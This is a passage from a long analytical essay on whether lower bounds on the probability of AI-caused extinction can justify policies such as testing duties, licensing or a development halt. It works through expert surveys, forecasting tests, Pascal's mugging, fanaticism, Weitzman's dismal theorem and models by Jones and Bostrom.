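In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collected sets of past events that an AI takeover or AI-caused extinction might resemble, and used them to produce starting probabilities. Freitas Groff expects people to revise these probabilities in light of other evidence, so they are estimates rather than lower bounds. This is true even though the author's own final probabilities, given in *AGI catastrophe and takeover*, a post about this work, were higher than the starting ones.

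The result also depends on which events a person chooses to compare AI with. Tokson's comparison with the species that humans have driven extinct suggests a high risk, since other species now die out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. But no technology has ever made humans extinct, which suggests a low risk. Getting a lower bound from the first comparison requires showing that advanced AI is at least as dangerous to humans as humans have been to other species, which is what the two sides disagree about.

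### The lowest answer and the average answer

When experts disagree this much, their lowest estimate is not a reliable lower bound, because it depends mostly on who is asked. Among the 11 public estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the lowest is LeCun's, at under 0.01%, and the next lowest is 10%. Adding people to a group can only lower its minimum or leave it unchanged, and a big enough survey will almost always include someone who answers zero. In a small group, everyone may make the same mistake, so the minimum may be too high. A group's lowest estimate is a lower bound only if the group includes every opinion that the evidence allows.

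An average uses all the answers, but different averages give very different results. The two groups in the sequel to the 2022 study gave estimates of 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary mean of these is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%.

High answers have the most influence on an ordinary mean. In the 2023 survey, at least one in 20 researchers answered 70% or more, so their answers contributed at least 3.5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%. If they had all answered 7% instead, the mean would have fallen by more than three points while the median stayed at 5%. A sceptic who answers one in a billion instead of one in 1,000 barely changes the mean.

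Multiplying uncertain probabilities has the same effect. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, independently of the others. The risk is then 0.1% in one case out of eight, 0.9% in three, 8.1% in three and 72.9% in one. The mean is 12.5%, although the risk is below 1% in half the cases. Nearly three-quarters of the mean comes from the worst case.

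Expected loss is proportional to probability, so a government that thinks all eight cases equally likely should still use their mean, 12.5%, to work out what a safeguard is worth. The median would ignore how high the risk is in the worst case. But the mean is a point estimate, only as reliable as the weights given to the cases, and it gives no reason to reject the cases below 1%.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

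Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no estimate of extinction risk from AI is justified enough to base public policy on. They start from the principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts the release of AI models must therefore be able to explain the probability behind that decision to the people it burdens.

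For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither a record of similar events nor a theory on which to base that explanation. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky and doesn't show whether people would lose control. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, likewise finds no clear framework for predicting what happens if AI systems design ever better successors. The official could instead trust a skilled forecaster's judgment, but when Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave, they found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

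They also suspect that the figures are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also encourage higher estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while overstating a tiny risk adds almost no penalty.

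### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

To show how hard it would be to catch such overstatement, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. Each predicts a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The difficulty can be measured by how many forecasts it would take for F, which is better by design, to have a 95% chance of the higher score.

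Under the logarithmic rule, it takes around a hundred million forecasts to detect F's advantage over G. The two behave differently only on events with a probability below 1%, which are one in 100 of all events. F's average advantage on those events is on the order of 0.01, so its average advantage over all events is on the order of 0.0001. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the random error in an average of N scores is √(0.1/N). After a million forecasts, this error is about 0.0003, which is larger than F's advantage. After a hundred million, it is about 0.00003, and the advantage starts to show. In general, the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the lowest probability that G will report. Under the Brier rule, which scores forecasts by their squared error, it grows as 1/ε⁶, which is a trillion when ε is 1%.

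These huge numbers depend on how the test is set up. If F and G answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, because the two would score identically on 99 questions in 100 and most of the luck would cancel out. If every question also had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, because around five of the events would happen and G would have predicted ten. A well-designed test could therefore detect G's error, but 1,000 questions about rare events is still far more than the 2022 tournament's total of 172 questions of all kinds, and nobody knows which events have true probabilities below 1%. Passing the test would also show skill at predicting other rare events, which might not carry over to AI.

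The example matters for lower bounds because a person who says "at least 1%" may, like G, just have a habit of never going lower. No existing track record would show whether they have that habit.

### Whether a modest lower bound survives

Tokson rejects the principle that Narayanan and Kapoor start from, because it would invalidate a large share of existing laws. Forecasters reply instead that anyone who supports or opposes a policy relies on some opinion about the risk, and that even calling a risk "negligible" is a vague probability judgment. They add that a number lets other people see how the forecaster responds to new evidence, such as a major AI-enabled cyberattack. This is a good reason to publish forecasts, but it does not establish a lower bound, because a forecaster can respond sensibly to all new evidence and still have started from a figure ten times too high.

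One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers objected that if nobody can justify the claim that the risk is above 1%, nobody can justify the claim that it is below 1% either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict freedom, who must therefore defend the high estimates they rely on. By that standard, a lower bound of 1% on extinction risk fails along with the point estimates. It is a weaker claim than "the risk is 5%", but it still needs evidence that the risk isn't as low as 0.1%, and neither surveys nor tournaments provide that.

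A lower bound used to persuade someone does not always have to meet that standard, because it only has to be one that person accepts. In the earlier example of four policies, testing and reporting duties were justified at any risk above 0.05%, while a long halt needed a risk of 3%. The sceptical group in the institute's collaboration put the risk at 0.12%. A typical member could reject everything the concerned group believed about AI and still support testing, if they accepted the example's costs and effects. An advocate of a halt would have to convince the sceptics that the risk is 25 times as high as their estimate.

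Another reader pointed out that the break-even calculation needs the risk without the policy, but forecasters usually predict what will happen, including any safeguards they expect governments to adopt. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 3.5% and sees a 50% chance that a government will adopt a policy that cuts the risk by 60%. The risk without the policy is then 5%. Such forecasts understate the risk that a useful policy would address, so the policy is slightly easier to justify.

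It is not enough to persuade everyone. If the risk is below 0.01%, as LeCun believes, even the testing duties are not worth their cost unless a catastrophe would cause more than five times the loss that the example assumes.

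## Very small probabilities and very large losses

A policy's break-even probability falls as the loss it aims to prevent grows. In the earlier example of four policies, the long halt was the best choice only if the risk of an AI catastrophe was above 3%, assuming a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could put the loss a billion times higher. The halt would then be the best choice at any risk above 3 in 100 billion.

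Hardly anyone could show the risk is lower than that, so the advocate of a halt no longer needs evidence about AI. This is a defect because the same reasoning would justify an equally costly halt to any activity that someone can connect to human extinction, however unlikely the route.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably does not exist, because belief might bring eternal happiness and disbelief an eternity in hell. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite stake, gives an infinite result. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor find similar reasoning among people who regard extinction as almost immeasurably bad because it would prevent all future lives. On that view, preventing extinction should always be everyone's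 top priority.

A standard reply to Pascal's wager is that there might be other gods, including one who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. The stakes are then infinite on both sides, and the calculation gives no answer.

The problem also arises with finite payoffs. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal sees a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger will keep such a promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal refuses because he thinks a promise that large is much less likely to be kept. This is a good answer because, if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise never makes the deal better.

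The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep any promise however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal expects to gain 100 days and lose one, so he hands over the wallet. He would have broken even at a probability of one in 1,000 quadrillion, a hundredth of his estimate. A lower estimate would not have changed the outcome, because the mugger could have promised more days.

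*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) gives a version of Pascal's mugging without magic, so a sceptic can't dismiss it by refusing to take magic seriously. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal for a pint, and bases his argument on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that everyday actions affect humanity's survival.

### Fanaticism and the case for a cut-off

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the principle behind Pascal's choice. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the view that, for any probability above zero, however small, and any modest good that is certain, some finite payoff is so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the certain good. Anyone who ranks options by expected value and sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be has to accept this.

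Wilkinson illustrates the problem with a donor who has $2,000 and can either buy bednets that will certainly save one life or fund research that might allow infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. Wilkinson shares the intuition that choosing the research is wrong but argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse.

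One of his arguments proceeds by small steps. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. A slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people seems better still. After about 21 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion, although each step looked like an improvement. To avoid preferring that tiny chance to saving one life for certain, a person must say that at some step no payoff, however large, makes up for losing a millionth of the chance.

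Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory must be reckless and accept the final gamble, or be timid and refuse some step, unless it gives up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same problem arises for bad outcomes, which are what matter in arguments about catastrophe.

Wilkinson admits that rejecting a step may not seem so bad, so he adds further arguments. A popular way to reject one is to cap how much value can count. But then multiplying all the stakes by the same number can reverse a decision, and so can adding the same amount of happiness to every outcome. The donor's choice between bednets and research could therefore depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

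Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the idea to a 1714 suggestion by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. One of Monton's reasons, as Wilkinson describes it, is that people live only once and will not face enough long shots for one to succeed. Wilkinson replies that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and that countless people make decisions that affect it, so long shots eventually succeed. But at the odds Pascal gave the mugger, a single success would take about 10 quadrillion gambles, more than a million for every person alive.

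The main difficulty with a probability cut-off is deciding what to apply it to. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game in which a player wins a random number of dollars. Suppose every whole number from −1 to 998 is equally likely. The player wins $498.50 on average and can lose at most $1. But each of the 1,000 results has a probability of only 0.1%, so a player who ignores every result below 1% has nothing left to consider. A government could dismiss a 1% risk from AI in the same way, by dividing it into 1,000 routes to disaster with a probability of 0.001% each.

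Repeated risks raise a similar problem. A driver who ignores the tiny chance of a fatal crash on each trip will never wear a seatbelt, although the risk over a lifetime of driving may be considerable. A cut-off therefore has to apply to the combined risk that a policy addresses, but any particular level still looks arbitrary.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for ignoring some small probabilities: the evidence is often too coarse to tell one tiny value from another. This reason suits policy better, because a person who cannot tell one in a billion from one in a trillion has no lower bound to compare with the break-even probability. It also lets people take account of small risks they can measure, such as a huge asteroid impact.

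### How much is at stake

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the other half of the calculation, the enormous value that some people give to the future. Many of these estimates rely on the assumption that humanity will have a very long future if it survives the present danger, but later dangers could still end that future.

Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Surviving the present century then has an expected value of v / r, counting this century and all later ones humanity might reach. That is five centuries' worth at a risk of 20% per century and a hundred at 1%. Eliminating this century's risk entirely raises the chance of survival by r, so the benefit is r × v / r = v, only one century's worth, whether the risk is 20% or 1%. The benefit doesn't depend on r because a higher risk makes a safeguard more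 likely to matter but also shortens the expected future it protects.

The result depends on the risk staying constant. If it fell to 0.01% per century after this one, surviving the present century would be worth about 10,000 centuries. Advocates who rely on such a figure therefore also need an upper bound on the risk in all later centuries. Evidence for that bound is even harder to find than evidence about AI today.

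### Weitzman's dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows that an expected loss can be infinite even when nobody assumes an infinite stake at the start. This result, called the "dismal theorem", concerns a society that does not know how widely its future consumption might vary, partly because it does not know how far the planet will warm as carbon dioxide builds up.

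1. If people knew the spread of possible outcomes exactly, growth in consumption could follow a bell curve. Its tails thin out so quickly that extreme collapses add little to the expected loss.
2. In reality, people must infer the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the values it might have turns the bell curve into a distribution with fat tails, in which the probability of a collapse falls much more slowly as the collapse gets worse. If the probability falls with the fifth power of the size, for example, a collapse twice as large is only 32 times less likely.
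3. The poorer people are, the more they value an extra unit of consumption. In Weitzman's model, this value grows exponentially with the size of the collapse (measured on a logarithmic scale).
4. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so ever worse collapses add ever more to the total. The expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is then infinite, and no sacrifice today is too large to secure it.

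More observations thin the tail, but no finite number removes the problem. Weitzman concluded that the more speculative a tiny probability of disaster is, the less safely analysts can ignore it. Rethink Priorities advises the opposite. Weitzman also objected to cutting off the tail at a chosen probability, because the answer would then depend on the cutoff.

Weitzman knew that nobody can act on an infinite answer, so he capped the loss using the value people place on avoiding death. The size of the cap then largely determines the answer. If society values its survival at 1,000 times its yearly consumption, then by his formula it should give up as much as 83% of consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If the multiple is 100, which Weitzman considered a rough figure for an individual life, the formula gives 33%.

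William Nordhaus, another climate economist, argued in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including that the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He pointed out that a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Real societies accept tiny risks when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

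For the total to diverge, the tail must also be fat enough and people must be averse enough to risk. Nordhaus measured the tail using falls in output in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Given his result, the total would diverge only with a coefficient of risk aversion of at least 4, and Weitzman had used 2. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Weitzman's point was that we can learn little from past data about disasters worse than any in the record. Nordhaus also argued that ice-core data put a ceiling of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of objection and replied that, even with a ceiling, the damage at very high temperatures would be almost completely uncertain.

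Nordhaus also objects that the theorem does not include any policies, and this objection matters more for policy. If no measure can stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect the decision, however much they add to the expected loss. In the break-even formula, the risk reduction would then be zero in exactly the cases where the loss is largest.

Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case that meets the theorem's conditions, but he wanted analysts to keep watching for one. His examples ranged from financial meltdowns to "robotic enslavement". Weitzman had included "runaway computer systems" among the few dangers whose worst case might be comparable to that of climate change. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particulars. Those ideas support examining worst cases closely, but they do not show how much to spend on prevention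 until someone sets a cap on the loss.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, US intelligence officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that a former head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission had met Osama bin Laden. Cheney said that the government had to treat even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to go nuclear "as a certainty" when deciding how to respond. The journalist Ron Suskind reported the remark in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), which the London Review of Books quotes.

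Cheney replaced the 1% with 100%, which makes the expected loss a hundred times larger. A sound bounding argument would have compared the 1% with the break-even probability of a particular response. In the example of four policies, the long halt has a net benefit of −40 units if the risk is 1%, but an official who treated that risk as a certainty would calculate 5,900 units.

The mathematician John Allen Paulos (2006) applied Cheney's 1% rule to gambling in *Who's Counting*. The chance of rolling a 12 with two dice is almost 3%, so a gambler who followed the rule would bet everything on it. Paulos also noted that doctors routinely vaccinate people against diseases they have far less than a 1% chance of catching. So 1% is too low a threshold for some actions and too high for others.

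Governments also face many threats at once. If officials respond at full strength to 100 separate threats that each have a 1% chance of being real, on average 99 of those responses are to threats that do not exist. In 2003 the United States repeatedly sent soldiers to Grand Central Station in New York because officials suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding plans in digital images. According to the London Review of Books, the suspicion turned out to be almost entirely unfounded.

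No government could apply the rule to everything. City Journal noted that a strict reading would seem to require closing America's borders, because any cargo ship might carry a nuclear bomb. In practice, officials choose which dangers to treat as certain. *The one per cent doctrine* (Bertram, 2008) pointed out that the US government applied the rule to security threats but not to climate change.

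Bengio's remark that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable does not make Cheney's mistake, because it leaves the probability at 1%.

### Telling an ordinary argument from a Pascalian one

An argument is Pascalian if it works only because the supposed loss is so large that the probability hardly matters. A reader can check for this by counting only people who are alive now, capping the loss, and considering a competing remote possibility. An ordinary bounding argument should still hold after all three changes.

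The table shows what a safeguard would be worth if it removed a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone, at four levels of that risk. If each life is worth 100 times a person's yearly consumption, which is Weitzman's rough figure, the deaths of all eight billion people now alive would be a loss worth 100 years of world consumption. The table leaves out future generations.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths among people now alive | Value of the safeguard, as time at the world's current rate of consumption |
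|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 5 weeks |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 9 hours |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | a third of a second |

At a probability of 1%, the safeguard is worth a great deal even to someone who gives no weight to future people. The comparison with Pascal's wager therefore does not fit this argument, and a critic has to dispute the 1% itself, as Narayanan and Kapoor also do. If the probability is one in a billion, the safeguard is worth about as much as a small research project, so an advocate has to count huge numbers of future lives to justify a costly pause.

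Capping the loss gives a similar result. Suppose the safeguard costs 1% of a year's world consumption. With a 1% risk, it breaks even if extinction is as bad as losing ten years of consumption, which is only a tenth of the value of the people now alive. With a risk of one in a billion, extinction would have to be as bad as losing 100 million years of consumption, a million times the value of the people now alive. Almost any reasonable cap would defeat the second argument and leave the first intact. (Wilkinson's objections concern caps as part of a theory of value. Here the cap only reveals how much an argument depends on extreme stakes.)

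The remaining check is whether the safeguard might itself cause a catastrophe. For example, a pause might delay an AI system that could have stopped a deadly pandemic. If the original risk is one in a billion, the safeguard lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10 billion. A two in 10 billion chance that the safeguard causes such a catastrophe would reverse the conclusion, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell which probability is larger.

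The check shows that the decision depends on the difference between such remote possibilities, which nobody can estimate. It does not require them to cancel out exactly, and it would be a mistake to assume that they do. Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*) calls it suspiciously convenient to suppose that they always balance exactly, and warns that a fanatic would have to spend all their effort looking for tiny differences between them.

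If the risk is 1%, the safeguard lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and a one-in-a-billion chance that it causes a comparable loss offsets only a millionth of that benefit. To reverse the conclusion on these grounds, a critic would have to show that the safeguard adds at least 0.1 percentage points of comparable risk.

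## When the policy carries risks of its own

A government that halts AI development might delay cures for deadly diseases, let less careful developers abroad take the lead, or create enforcement powers that a later ruler could abuse. The break-even calculation so far includes only the policy's monetary cost. If the policy could itself cause a catastrophe, a lower bound on the AI risk is not enough to justify it, because the justification also depends on how likely the policy is to cause that catastrophe.

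### Adding the policy's own risk

Let q be the chance that the policy causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, and M the loss from it. The net benefit becomes:

net benefit = p × r × L − C − q × M

The break-even probability rises accordingly:

p* = (C + q × M) / (r × L)

In the example of four policies, an AI catastrophe would cost 10,000 units, and the long halt was better than licensing if the AI risk was above 3%. Suppose that the halt, unlike licensing, brings a 0.5% chance of an equally large loss by another route, such as a war over enforcement. That adds 50 units to the halt's expected cost, so it now costs 140 units more than licensing. It still removes a further 30% of the risk, so it is better only if the AI risk is above 140 / (0.3 × 10,000), or about 4.7%.

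| Chance that the halt causes an equal loss | Halt beats doing nothing if AI risk is above | Halt beats licensing if AI risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| 2% | 5% | 9.7% |

Suppose one official puts the AI risk at 4% and another puts it at 8%. Both should prefer the halt to licensing if the halt is harmless, and licensing if the halt has a 2% chance of causing an equal loss. Their disagreement about AI makes no difference in either case, and they would do better to study the side effects of a halt. The halt is best at both of their figures only if its own risk is below 0.3%, and licensing is best at both only if that risk is above 1.5%.

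So advocates of a halt need both a lower bound on p and an upper bound on q. The upper bound may be just as hard to defend, since no government has ever enforced a worldwide halt to a technology this valuable.

### Which part of the formula a harm affects

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Not all of them belong in q.

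| Possible harm | Effect in the formula |
|---|---|
| Medical and economic benefits arrive later | Higher cost, C |
| Development moves to less careful companies or states | Smaller risk reduction, r |
| Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances abruptly when the pause ends | Smaller risk reduction, r |
| The body that enforces the pause becomes an instrument of totalitarian rule | Higher policy-caused risk, q |
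| Countries accuse one another of cheating and go to war | Higher policy-caused risk, q |

A high enough AI risk can justify a more expensive policy, but it may not justify one that reduces the risk by less. Suppose that a halt has a 60% chance of stopping all dangerous development and a 40% chance of moving it to another country. If AI is equally dangerous there, the halt removes 60% of the risk, as in the example. If it is twice as dangerous there, the halt removes only 20%, which is less than licensing removes at a tenth of the cost. Proving that AI is extremely dangerous would not then make the halt the better choice.

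Researchers disagree about whether rivals would stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would strike every competitor alike. The danger therefore cancels out of each competitor's decision about when to deploy, and making the catastrophe bigger does not deter anyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) finds that self-interest can favour a moratorium when the harm from losing control of superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of geopolitical supremacy. A country that stops alone is still exposed to whatever its rivals build, so much depends on whether countries can stop together.

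Advocates of a treaty acknowledge some of these difficulties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on both computing power and research. It expresses the hope that the research ban would do negligible damage outside AI, but that hope does not establish an upper bound on the damage. It also advises world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths, because a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially and still be too short.

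### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Economists have studied delayed benefits more closely than the other harms. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for rapid growth. In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% or 2% chance of ending humanity, risks that Jones says are made up. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual methods, or six times average annual consumption per person.

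Another year of AI is worthwhile if the extra growth, 10% of consumption, exceeds the expected loss of life, which is six times the yearly risk. Society should therefore stop at once if the risk is above 10% / 6, or about 1.7% a year. A lower bound of 1.7% a year is enough to justify stopping for anyone who accepts the 10% growth figure and the multiplier of six.

Below that threshold, the answer depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Lives become more valuable relative to consumption as incomes rise, and with a risk of 1% a year, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, society reaches that point after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much as today and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. If each doubling is worth half as much as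 the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

In the other model, society chooses once between normal growth of 2% a year and an AI that carries a one-time risk of extinction. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
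|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the second row, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, a year of life today is worth 6 and can never be worth more than 7, and ordinary growth would bring people part of the way there anyway. The model sets no such ceiling on the gains from longer lives. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people who might gain another century have good reason to accept some risk.

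Suppose everyone agreed that the risk of extinction was exactly 10%. On the assumptions in the lower two rows, society should reject an AI that only makes people rich but accept one that also doubles their lifespans. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would therefore not settle the decision without evidence of how much AI would improve medicine. Jones assumes the halved death rate rather than deriving it from evidence.

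Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on AI's medical benefits. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no medical benefit (again assuming each doubling of consumption is worth half as much as the last). If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

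Jones points out two omissions that make these limits look too generous. The model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people think extinction is worse. It also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include that option and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, reported cases in which some pause is best.

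### Bostrom's case for accepting a large risk

Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, and assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine could reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately therefore raises life expectancy, compared with never launching it, if the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies:

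(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who declines is safe.

The 97% is the break-even point of a bounding argument for building superintelligence. But the comparison is with never building it at all, and few of the alternatives are so extreme. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Let m be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), n the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and s the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the remaining risk is above:

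(m − n) / (m + s)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, s is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19%. If it halves the risk each year, the threshold is 3.4%. So the option to wait reduces the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 19% or less, with the same assumed benefits.

The best delay gets longer as safety work slows, but falls to zero if the work is slow enough. For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90% a year, 3.9 years if it falls by 50% and 9.4 years if it falls by 10%. At 1% a year it gives no delay, because people would die during the wait while the risk barely fell. An advocate of a pause must therefore defend claims about both the danger and the pace of safety research.

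Bostrom's more elaborate models favour moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sees a similar advantage in pausing late, since stronger models can help with the research and the findings have less time to go out of date. It also notes that a late pause leaves society less protected from dangers that come earlier.

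Bostrom's timing model overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. Its constant death rate of 1/40 implies about 200 million deaths in each year of delay, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. The actual rate is lower because most people now alive are young and deaths are concentrated in old age. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a delay of eight months with the 1/40 rate and about a decade with the actual rate.

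Averaging over everyone alive also hides who gains and who loses. A launch certain to kill 96% of people would still raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56, because the survivors would live so long. Bostrom then allows for people valuing later years of life less than earlier ones, which makes longer delays optimal but does not change the general pattern.

The most important omission is people not yet born. For humanity's survival, the only risk in waiting a year is that something else destroys civilisation in that time, which is far less likely than an individual dying. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed AI against such background dangers and found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational. Binder also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. This result and Bostrom's can both be right because they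 consider different interests, so a government would have to decide whose interests count before using either limit.

One reader complained in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people would cite the paper in favour of acceleration even though it assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people might be one component of a more plausible view, and the paper disclaims any policy recommendation. The reader's prediction was reasonable, since the mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances.

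### Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, society should guard against serious harms before science has established them. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) applies this principle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. On this argument, people who want to build AGI should have to justify doing so because the potential harms include extinction.

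In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) criticized the strong form of the precautionary principle, which he defined as a demand for regulation whenever an activity may endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argued that this rule gives no guidance, because regulation and inaction both create risks and the rule forbids them both. A regulator who requires long trials of new drugs protects some patients from unsafe drugs but lets others die waiting for treatments that work. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal instead.

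According to Sunstein, the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people consider just one side of the risks. They feel losing what they have more keenly than missing out on gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign. Someone who vividly pictures an AI catastrophe, but not the patients an earlier cure would have saved, will think that halting AI development is obviously cautious. Bostrom makes the same point with his comparison to surgery.

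Sunstein accepted that this criticism does not refute the weak form of the principle, which says only that lack of certainty is no excuse for doing nothing. That form is compatible with a break-even calculation. The criticism also does not imply that the dangers on the two sides are equal. Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* gives the example of saving energy to avoid drilling offshore oil wells. Drilling risks a catastrophe, while saving energy carries no appreciable risk. Duties to test and report on AI models are closer to that case than a worldwide halt is.

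A more ambitious reply limits precaution to the worst harms. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposed special precautions against catastrophes and against irreversible harms whose size and likelihood regulators do not know. In the second case, regulators should pay to keep their options open, much as an investor might buy land with gold under it in case mining becomes profitable. A temporary pause on AI can be reversed, unlike extinction.

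The value of such an option depends on what people would learn. Suppose the AI risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and the long halt has a 0.5% chance of causing an equal loss. A government that must choose now should use the average, 5%, and choose the halt, for a net benefit of 150 units. If a short pause revealed the true risk, the government could choose licensing if the risk was 1%, for a net benefit of 20 units, or the halt if it was 9%, for 390. The average is 205, which is 55 more than choosing now, so the pause is worth up to 55 units. The pause is worth nothing if, as Irving expects, the basic disagreements persist until it is too late.

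However, irreversibility can also count against a pause. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) acknowledged that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Deaths during a pause, for example, cannot be undone when it ends. Restricting the principle to catastrophes from which humanity could not recover would make it clearer by excluding most delayed benefits. But it would still cover a permanent global dictatorship that grew out of the system for enforcing a halt, or a pause that became permanent and deprived humanity of the benefits of superintelligence.

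### Bounding every term, and the mirror-image test

If a halt could itself cause another catastrophe, a bounding argument for it must use the highest credible values for that risk and the resulting loss, along with the cautious values described earlier for the AI risk, risk reduction, loss and cost. Under these assumptions, the halt must still do better than the best alternative, which may be licensing rather than doing nothing.

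Suppose the two officials agree only that the AI risk is between 4% and 8% and that the halt's own risk is between 0% and 2%. In the case least favourable to the halt, where the AI risk is 4% and the halt's own risk is 2%, the halt is 170 units worse than licensing, so the bounding argument for it fails.

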